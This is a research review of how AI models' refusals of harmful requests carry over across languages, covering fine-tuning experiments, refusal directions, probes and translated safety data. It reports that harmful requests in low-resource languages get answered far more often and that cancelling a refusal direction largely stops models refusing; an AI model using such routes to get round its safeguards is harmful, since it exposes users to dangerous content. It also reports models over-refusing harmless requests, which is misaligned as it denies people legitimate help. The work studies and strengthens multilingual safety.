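English data gave a lower harmful-answer rate than data in the test language in seven of the eleven languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian. The average rate was 2.7% with English data and 3.4% with test-language data. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient, which rests mainly on results from the 70B model. The only single-language run with that model used English, so it is unclear whether 2,889 Slovenian examples would have fixed its weakness in Slovenian.

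Refusals spread much less well in the other direction. The 8B model still answered 35% of harmful requests in English after training on Latvian, and 27% after training on Lithuanian. Data quality may be part of the reason. A researcher read 100 examples per language in machine translation and found that the answer DPO was meant to discourage was dangerous in 93 of the English examples but only 63 of the Latvian ones. However, the count for French was also 63, and French data protected other languages almost as well as English data did.

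Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, and results for some language pairs support this. After training on Slovak data, the model's harmful-answer rate was lowest in Czech (4.61%), slightly below its rate in Slovak. Training on Spanish data led to a lower rate in Portuguese (1.93%) than training on Portuguese data did (4.86%).

However, relatedness often mattered less than the advantage of English. The model answered a smaller share of harmful Polish requests after training on English, French or German data than after training on Czech data. Latvian is the closest living relative of Lithuanian, but the model answered 18% of harmful Lithuanian requests after Latvian training and 15% after Polish training. A customer with no safety examples in its own language could not safely assume that a closely related language is the best substitute.

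### Replies in the wrong language

As a side effect of the new training, the 8B model replied less often in the user's language (last two columns of the table). After English-only training, the share of Slovak test requests that received a Slovak reply fell from 74% to 23%. The equivalent share fell from 88% to 45% for German and from 82% to 41% for Czech. Many of the other replies were probably in English, since this training had rewarded only English refusals. The problem also occurred with multilingual data. After training on all twelve languages, the 8B model replied in French to only 22% of French requests. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language after training on any of the mixes, except that its share for Italian fell to 86% after training on all twelve languages.

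Switching languages may explain why English-only training seemed to work better on the small model than on the large one. A model that responds to a harmful Slovak request in English can draw on the English refusals that the training strengthened. After English-only training, the 8B model replied in a language other than Slovak about three-quarters of the time and answered 3.6% of the harmful requests, while the 70B model stayed in Slovak and answered 13.5%.

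Several of the single-language runs fit this explanation. After training on Italian or Portuguese, the 8B model replied in Slovak 79% and 71% of the time, respectively, and answered about a quarter of harmful Slovak requests. After training on French, it replied in Slovak only 8% of the time and answered 1.9% of the harmful requests. But after training on Latvian, it also rarely replied in Slovak (16%) and still answered 18% of them, so replying in a different language from the user's evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

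Some released models behave in the same way. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered at most 2% of the harmful requests in each of the twelve languages, and it nearly always refused with the same short English sentence. Only 1% of its replies to German requests were in German. Such a refusal is safe, but it may not help a patient who reads no English, especially one who needed a crisis line or a warning about a dose.

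The 8B model also lost some of its ability to do harmless work. The researchers gave each version simple writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and a judge model rated how well it did them on a scale from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the average fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after training on all twelve languages. The 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.48 and 3.31, respectively. Some of the published scores for correctness and fluency are identical in a way that suggests a copying error, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, a score close to the minimum suggests that the 8B model's low harmful-answer rate in these languages was less useful to a customer than it appears.

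### Less consistent results from supervised fine-tuning

RefusEU used preference training, whereas many customers use supervised fine-tuning. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to compare English-only with English-and-Italian safety examples on small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem, since bilingual training repeatedly did worse than the other methods they tried. Changing the prompt's instructions was generally effective.

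English-only DPO worked well for Italian in RefusEU, cutting harmful answers from about 65% to 3–4% in both models. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. A model without refusals can improve a lot with almost any safety data, while a released model that already refuses most harmful requests can easily lose as much as it gains. Unlike supervised training, DPO also shows the model the harmful answer to avoid. Hawkins and colleagues saw refusals strengthen or weaken in the same three model families after training on harmless data, so some of the inconsistency in Italian may come from fine-tuning small models rather than from the language of the safety examples.

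Experiments with much more multilingual data have had better results. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into training data in 44 languages. They added harmless counterparts and general instructions, trained several models with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and tested them on harmful requests in up to 60 languages.

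For Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmful-answer rate fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after supervised fine-tuning and was 2.0% after DPO. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 14.1%, then fell to 5.3%. For Olmo-3-7B, the harmful-answer rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9% over both steps, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Both models also got worse at school mathematics. Llama's score dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%, a drop that Neuwinger and colleagues think may come from the quality of their general instructions.

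The training helped almost as much in languages it left out as in those it included. This is good evidence that refusals learned in many languages can carry over to others. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training in English alone, because the main results include no English-only run for comparison.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a less favorable result for languages left out of training. Safety data in high-resource languages contained useful knowledge, but the model could not apply it reliably in other languages unless training also included some data in those languages. The 70B model's results in RefusEU follow this pattern.

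Meta reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so Meta needed good safety data for each one. Meta also found that some languages benefited from transfer while others needed more data of their own. The models are now old, and the paper describes Meta's own safety training before release. A developer at that stage can afford to collect data in every supported language, but a customer with a single fine-tuning job usually can't.

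### Experiments closer to a customer's job

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied how much usefulness a model loses through safety training. Of the training mixes, theirs most resembles a customer's. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to refuse, and trained two versions on 60,000 ordinary instructions divided equally among English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. One version received 20,000 more ordinary instructions in these languages, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples. Safety examples made up 25% of the second version's data, far more than in Amazon's sample mixes. Starting from a model without refusal training resembles the option that AWS recommends to Nova customers who also want good general performance.

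The researchers then gave both versions harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a judge model chose the more useful answer. They define the cost of safety training in language L as

Cost_L = P(the judge prefers the version without safety examples, in language L)

A score of 50% means that the judge has no overall preference, and a higher score means that the safety examples made the answers less useful. The score was 57.9% in English, 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.5% in Chinese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. Twenty thousand English safety examples made the model's answers to sensitive questions less useful in English but not in the other four languages. The researchers left out Korean because both versions often produced garbled text in it.

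Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that safety behavior was activated less outside English. We would expect this if the model had learned caution mainly in English, as in the clinic example. But they did not test these two versions on harmful requests, so the model may still have learned to refuse clearly harmful requests in Thai. The safety data also included examples meant to prevent excess refusal, which may have carried over to other languages more easily than the refusals did.

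The pattern may also be particular to Qwen3. The larger released Qwen3 model likewise lost less usefulness in other languages than in English when the researchers compared it with a version whose refusals had been removed. In the same kind of comparison, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 lost more usefulness in other languages than in English, by an average of 19 and 11 percentage points respectively.

The recipe for the 20,000 English safety examples came from the open model Olmo 3. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a later version, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it answered none of 200 harmful requests in English but 13.7% of the translated versions. If its safety training was also in English, the protection did not fully carry over to other languages. Olmo's weaker general ability in many of those languages could also have contributed to the gap.

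Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, did test a non-English job in its own language, but they repaired the model by editing its weights and added no safety examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 Chinese instructions mixed with 50,000 English ones. To restore its refusals, they used English data to estimate how the weights of a safe model differ from those of an unsafe one, and added part of that difference to the fine-tuned model:

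θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ · (θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

Here θ_tuned is the set of weights after the Chinese fine-tuning, θ_safe is the original model, and θ_unsafe is a version whose refusals the researchers deliberately weakened. They set γ, which controls the size of the correction, to 0.5. Like English safety examples, the method takes all its information about what to refuse from English.

They tested the models with 550 harmful questions in English and with Chinese and Vietnamese translations of those questions. The table shows the results for the Chinese job with a LoRA adapter.

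| Test language | Original model | After the Chinese job | After the correction | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 36.0% | 15.0% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.4% | 25.3% | 65% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.7% | 38.9% | 42% |

The English-derived correction helped in all three languages, but least in Chinese, where the repaired model still answered more than a third of the harmful questions. Testing only in English would have underestimated that share at 15%. The correction barely changed the model's score on a Chinese reasoning test (65.0% before, 64.2% after).

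When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the correction appeared to work better in Chinese, lowering the harmful-answer rate from 49.4% to 25.3%. However, the 25.3% and two other figures in the Chinese results exactly match figures in the Vietnamese results, so they may be copying errors. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on Hindi, and the correction lowered its harmful-answer rate from 21.2% to 6.2%, but they tested it only with English questions.

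After a job with only English instructions, the same correction still undid less of the increase in Chinese (46%) than in Vietnamese (56%). The language of the job therefore probably doesn't explain why Chinese refusals were harder to restore.

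## Why refusals carry over to some languages better than others

After English-only safety training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the RefusEU experiments answered 2% of harmful requests in Polish but 20% in Slovenian. To explain such differences, researchers have examined what a model computes between reading a request and answering it. One explanation is that the model detects harmful requests in every language it can read, but in some languages this detection doesn't trigger a refusal. The other is that it detects harm less well in languages with little training text.

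### How researchers detect harmfulness inside a model

To look for signs that a model recognizes harmful requests, researchers examine its hidden states, usually at the last token of the request, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. The model represents harmfulness internally if harmful and harmless requests produce systematically different states.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for this difference. The usual kind multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

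P(harmful | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labeled requests and leave the model unchanged. If a probe fitted on English requests also works on Swahili ones, the two languages must produce a similar difference. The model may not use that difference when it produces an answer, though, so the result is only a correlation.

A refusal direction is the same difference between averages that Hawkins and colleagues used to measure drift:

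r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Since r is a list of the same length as a hidden state, researchers can add it to the state while the model is running:

h′ = h + α · r

Here α sets the strength of the addition. Arditi and colleagues tried this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Adding r made models refuse harmless instructions, and canceling it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the state and saw the answers change.

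The term "refusal direction" is somewhat imprecise, because the subtraction can capture both the detection of harm and the preparation of a refusal. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that these have separate directions. A model can therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

### What the two explanations predict

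Multiplying each request's hidden state by r gives a harmfulness score. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3, and that in English harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. If every score is four points lower in Swahili, the model refuses no Swahili requests, although harmful ones still score higher than harmless ones. English safety examples could help by strengthening the connection between the score and refusal, if the two languages share this connection. A few Swahili examples might then be enough to correct the cutoff.

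Now suppose that harmful and harmless Swahili requests both score between 0 and 3. Lowering the cutoff would make the model refuse more of both. English examples might make the model more cautious in Swahili, but they would not teach it which Swahili requests are harmful. It would probably need more Swahili data to learn that. The two explanations therefore differ on whether a model can refuse more of the harmful requests without also refusing more of the harmless ones.

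Researchers measure how well scores separate the two groups with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = P( score(harmful) > score(harmless) )

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, it would be 1 in the first Swahili case even though the model refused nothing.

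### Adding the English direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. The refusal directions they computed for different languages were nearly parallel. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, adding the English direction cut harmful answers to nearly zero in most languages. Directions computed from German and Thai requests worked about as well. The main exception was Yoruba, the least-resourced language in the set.

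Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested whether a safety vector carries over between English and Arabic. They computed the vector the same way as a refusal direction, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then built it permanently into the model's weights. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the 2025 experiment on one model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often models answered harmful requests before and after researchers added the English direction. The Arabic figures are 100% minus the published refusal rates.

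| Study | Model | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 2.0% | 0% |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Arabic | 28.2% | 13.3% |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Yi-6B | Arabic | 65.4% | 22.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 58% | 28% |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
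| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction reduced harmful answers in every case, which is causal evidence that the languages share at least part of the refusal mechanism. In Yi-6B, it worked better on Arabic requests than a direction computed from Arabic requests, which left the harmful-answer rate at 49.1%. If a model rarely refuses requests in a language, the difference between its average states for harmful and harmless requests in that language may contain little that produces refusals.

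Bashkir and Tajik seem to fit this pattern. Ivanova concludes that directions computed from these languages do not reliably affect refusals in any language. However, canceling the Tajik direction raised the harmful-answer rate from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so the Tajik direction must contain some of the shared signal. The signal may also be strongest at different layers in different languages. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one several layers after the layer Ivanova used for the main tests, and the Tajik direction several layers before it.

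These experiments don't establish that the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each language, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The English direction can trigger refusals in Tajik even if the model can't make that distinction in Tajik. Ivanova, like Wang and colleagues, reports the effect of the addition only on harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested harmless requests only in English, and the three models still answered at least 95% of them.

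Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to models' weak recognition of harmful requests. In their plots, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but were closer together in other languages, and the harmful requests that models answered lay between the clusters. This evidence is correlational, and their own measurements do not consistently fit the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 versus 0.22 on a standard measure), yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

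### Can models refuse more harmful requests but not more harmless ones?

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested this more directly on Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They used requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and paired each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. In the middle of the network, the directions that separated harmful from harmless requests were almost the same in every language. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages.

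The researchers then reran Indian-language requests that the model had previously answered, adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Because the harmfulness direction affected the two groups so differently, the model must have distinguished between them. This is strong causal evidence that recognizing harm is only weakly linked to refusal in these languages, though the samples were small and the 65% figure could plausibly be between 50% and 78%.

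The later steps were less alike across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer passes a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose activity was most closely associated with harmful requests. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. This is only a correlation, but if the last steps toward a refusal are separate, English safety examples could strengthen the steps used for English without doing much for Tamil.

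*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) also found that languages share safety-related features most in the middle layers. The study compared eight languages, none of them low-resource, in three models. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety features were closely tied to features that identify the language of a request, but in Gemma-2-9B the two remained largely separate. English safety examples may therefore carry over differently in different model families.

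Another causal test supports the idea that other languages share part of the safety mechanism used in English. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for small groups of weights that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. When they switched off the groups that other languages shared with English, the average harmful-answer rate in those languages rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen groups changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. Languages that shared more of these groups with English were also safer, but this is a correlation across only a few languages.

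*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides the broadest evidence for a weak link, covering three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Yet a direction computed from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Harmful requests had lower scores in these languages, as in the first Swahili case above. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it.

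The researchers also used a small classifier to decide when to add the direction, after tuning it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in each target language. On average, refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had mislabeled as harmless 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had correctly labeled 68% of such requests, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were split about evenly between these two types. Gemma's main remaining problem therefore seems to have been recognizing harmful requests, while Qwen's seems to have been refusing the ones it recognized. The classifier's mistakes are only an approximate guide to what the model itself fails to recognize.

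### The LoDNA study of four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found much less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, adapts Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote them to fit local culture and ways of speaking, so each harmful request has a literal and a localized version.

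For each language, they computed the same kind of average difference, r_lang, and then calculated how much of the English refusal direction, r_en, it contains:

retained signal = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests in another language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0% they do not differ along it, and a negative value means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. The table gives the results at layer 16, with the literal version before the localized one.

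| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Eleven of the twelve pairs of language and model retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

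The models represented the literal and localized versions of the harmful requests almost alike. Subtracting the average representation of the harmless requests from the average for each version gave two differences with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996. But because both subtractions use the same harmless average, any general difference between the harmful and harmless sets, such as their topics, makes the two versions look more similar. Individual pairs of requests may also differ more than the averages do.

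Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the meaning of these requests but do not connect it to their safety mechanisms. In one example, Mistral gave a fluent answer to a harmful Swahili request, so it had evidently interpreted the request correctly. But the low retained signal fits weak recognition equally well, since a model that failed to recognize harm in Hausa would also show little of the English signal. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and they did not alter the models' hidden states to see whether refusals would return.

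Their result for Swahili in Qwen2.5 is also hard to reconcile with *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, which found that harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones in low-resource languages. A retained signal of −1.1% means that harmful requests scored slightly lower on average. The studies used different requests, took their directions from different languages and measured the signal at different layers. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik show that measuring at one fixed layer can miss a signal that is stronger at another.

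### Harmless requests that look harmful

The choice of harmless requests may explain some of the disagreement. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* used everyday instructions that look nothing like harmful requests, so a probe could separate the two groups by style or subject without detecting harm. Balani and Panda tested this by training probes only on English requests and applying them to machine translations in nine other languages.

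The easy test combines openly harmful requests with everyday instructions. The hard test uses XSTest, a public set in which harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones, for example by using a violent word in an innocent sense. Length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy test, compared with 0.53 in the hard test. The table gives the probes' AUROC for English and seven of the other languages.

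| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
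| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In the easy test, the AUROC was above 0.98 in every language except Amharic, which fell short in both models, and Telugu, which fell short in one. (The paper reports that all the languages were above 0.98.) In the hard test, the probes still worked well in the better-resourced languages, but they were much less accurate in Swahili and Telugu, and little better than chance in Amharic.

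Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness becomes weaker in low-resource languages. Their conclusion is a serious objection to the idea that models detect harm equally well in every language, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. They never trained a probe on Amharic requests, and an English probe would miss harmfulness that a model could represent along a different direction or at a different layer in Amharic. The two tests also use different harmful requests, so the harmless requests may not account for the whole drop.

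Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason Telugu's AUROC fell 5 to 11 times as much as Arabic's and Vietnamese's between the two tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the wording matched the original, and the three languages had similar scores. But this check could miss a word translated in the wrong sense, because translating it back may restore the original English word. Such mistakes matter more in the hard test, where a single word can determine whether a request is harmful.

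The results from Sarvam-30B limit how far this objection applies. Its test also matched harmless requests to harmful ones, and the model still distinguished between them in five Indian languages. But Sarvam-30B was built for those languages, so the result may be weak evidence about a general model working in Amharic. Balani and Panda's own figures for Hindi remained high in the hard test.

### Splitting words into many tokens

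Part of the problem may arise before the first layer, in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. It has whole-word tokens mostly for languages that were common in the data used to build it, and it splits words in other languages into fragments. On Balani and Panda's hard test, Qwen2.5 used 1.1 tokens in Mandarin for every word of the English version, compared with 5.2 in Amharic and 8.2 in Telugu. The model has to combine the fragments before it can work out what the request means, which may leave a weaker harm signal at the last token, where the probe reads it.

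Languages with more tokens per word tended to have a larger drop in AUROC between the easy and hard tests. The correlation was 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only Aya's was statistically significant. Once the researchers accounted for token splitting and translation quality, the amount of training text available in a language no longer clearly predicted the drop. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effects of these three factors.

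Token splitting doesn't fully explain why refusals carry over to some languages better than others. Qwen used slightly more tokens per word in Hindi than in Amharic, yet its AUROC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues suspect that splitting distorted their Amharic measurements, and some of the models' Amharic answers contained corrupted script. A customer can't fix token splitting by adding safety examples in English or Amharic, because they don't change the tokenizer.

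### What to expect from English safety examples

Most of the evidence suggests that models recognize harm in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and German much as they do in English, so English safety examples should protect these languages to some extent, as they did in most of the RefusEU tests. It is unclear how well current models tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Amharic or Bashkir. English examples may do little in these languages, or may make models refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. A customer working in such a language would need to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because everyday questions would not reveal the unnecessary refusals.

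All of this evidence about training is indirect, because adding a direction changes a model's hidden states in one chosen way, while fine-tuning can change many things at once. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested both in English on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model refused 99.8% of harmful requests at first and 82.7% after fine-tuning on a public set of ordinary instructions. Building the safety vector into the model after fine-tuning raised the refusal rate only to 85.5%, but building it in before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. So a loss of strength along the refusal direction probably doesn't explain all the damage, even in English.

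## Translated and locally written safety examples

A customer who wants safety examples in its users' language can translate English ones, adapt the translations to local conditions, or pay local people to write new ones. Each option usually costs more than the one before. Recent experiments give fairly good evidence that translated examples help, even in some low-resource languages. There is much less evidence that localized examples protect a chat model better than good translations do.

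### One example in three versions

In an invented English example, an employer asks for a receptionist ad that will keep "the wrong crowd" away, and uses a slur for Mexicans. The safe answer declines to exclude people by origin, explains that US law forbids it, names the US agency that handles complaints, and offers to describe the skills the job requires. The table shows what each method might produce from this example for Brazil.

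| Part of the example | Literal translation | Adapted version | Written in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "A multidão errada", word for word, which sounds odd | "Certo tipo de gente" ("a certain kind of people") | "Boa aparência" ("good appearance"), which employers have used as code for white applicants |
| Slur | An insult for Mexicans that means little in Brazil | An insult for migrants from Brazil's Northeast | None, since the coded phrase replaces it |
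| Law | US law | Brazil's 1995 law against discrimination in hiring | The same Brazilian law |
| Institution | The US agency | Brazil's labor prosecutors | Brazil's labor prosecutors |
| Refusal | Correct but possibly stiff | Natural Portuguese with the same reasoning | Explains why the phrase shuts people out |

The literal version would still teach a model to refuse a discriminatory request in Portuguese, but also to send Brazilians to an American agency. Adaptation corrects the referral but probably wouldn't produce the request about "good appearance", because nothing in the English original suggests it. A model trained on that request would also need harmless examples with the same phrase, such as a question about a shop window, or it might learn to refuse any request containing the phrase.

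*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for test data. Its 45,000 prompts in 12 languages include translated prompts, "transcreated" ones (translated and then adapted) and native ones, which people originally wrote in the language. To adapt a prompt, the researchers translated it with a language model or Google Translate. A model then checked whether the result kept the harmful intent and suited the culture, and rewrote it if not. Human annotators made the final corrections. For prompts about crime, the researchers also consulted local laws.

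In samples of prompts translated by a language model, 71% of the plain Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After the full process, the rates were 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay. Some of the original errors may have been failures to adapt the prompts rather than mistranslations, since the aim was to judge how well the prompts were adapted.

Errors of meaning can do particular harm in training. A translated prompt can lose its harmful intent, as Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Translating Safety*, a policy primer from the research lab Cohere For AI. If the prompt is still paired with a refusal, the example teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. Careful checking can prevent most such errors. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), professionals twice proofread the machine translations for XSafety, a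 set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, and over 99% of a 10% sample then passed inspection. But a proofreader who checks only for accuracy would leave the American agency in the Brazilian example.

Filtering can also reduce the amount of data needed. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes an experiment in which Paul and colleagues translated preference data into Hindi. Training on 40,000 translations that had passed quality checks worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unchecked ones. The data covered general behavior, so the result may not hold for refusals.

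Native prompts have gaps too. Ning and colleagues took many of their native prompts from forums and social media and kept those that two automatic classifiers marked as harmful. This filter could have removed prompts with coded phrases that the classifiers didn't recognize, although native speakers and language experts also contributed prompts. The paper breaks down its main results by language and type of harm, not by how the prompts were written, so they don't show whether native prompts are harder for models than translated ones.

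Safety training in a language may need harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored better on safety in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also treated more harmless prompts as risky in those languages. Ning and colleagues suspect that its training had too few borderline harmless examples in Arabic and Thai.

### Translated examples in low-resource languages

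In 2024, translating safety examples seemed to work poorly for the languages that needed it most. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English set of safety examples and used it to train Llama-2-7B, which had no earlier safety training. They trained and tested the model in five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh (a form of Mongolian). The table shows average harmful-answer rates before and after training, with Meta's own chat version for comparison.

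| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated examples | 77.4% → 57.4% | 80.4% → 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on translated examples | 77.4% → 66.0% | 80.4% → 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 77.4% → 35.6% | 80.4% → 57.0% |

Supervised training lowered the rate by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning did worse, and Shen and colleagues traced this to the model that scored the answers during training. In low-resource languages, it picked the better of two answers 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they trained on one low-resource language at a time, refusals did not improve in that language or any other.

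Shen and colleagues blamed the scarcity of text in low-resource languages during pretraining, the first stage of training. They argued that the safety data couldn't be responsible because it was balanced across languages. They also trained ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining, on the same safety examples. It gave harmful answers 68.2% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2.

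This only weakly supports their explanation. ALMA's rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower (55.0% against 57.4%), so the gap between the two groups remained 13.2 points. Translation quality is another possible cause, because data balanced in amount across languages can still vary in quality. The researchers used one fairly small model to translate the training data, the test prompts and the answers, and they acknowledge that its mistakes may have affected the results.

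The rates also leave out irrelevant answers. After supervised training, about 62% of answers in high-resource languages and 72% in low-resource ones were irrelevant, so the table covers only a minority of the model's answers.

Newer models have responded much better to translated data. Neuwinger and colleagues, whose average results for 44 training languages appear earlier, also published results for each language. The next table shows results for six low-resource languages, three of which were absent from the safety training, for Llama-3.1-8B and the Swiss open model Apertus-8B before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

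| Language | In the safety training? | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, harmless requests refused | Apertus, harmful answers | Apertus, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 15.3% → 3.6% | 0.0% → 4.5% | 31.8% → 1.3% | 0.0% → 4.3% |
| Swahili | Yes | 16.8% → 2.6% | 5.8% → 5.6% | 13.9% → 1.4% | 7.1% → 10.5% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 20.4% → 2.4% | 0.0% → 14.7% | 26.7% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 27.3% |
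| Urdu | No | 22.8% → 1.5% | 2.7% → 13.3% | 7.6% → 1.3% | 16.0% → 9.9% |
| Hausa | No | 8.7% → 3.6% | 10.4% → 7.7% | 11.1% → 6.9% | 3.8% → 0.0% |
| Zulu | No | 26.9% → 6.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 12.4% → 9.7% | 3.3% → 0.0% |

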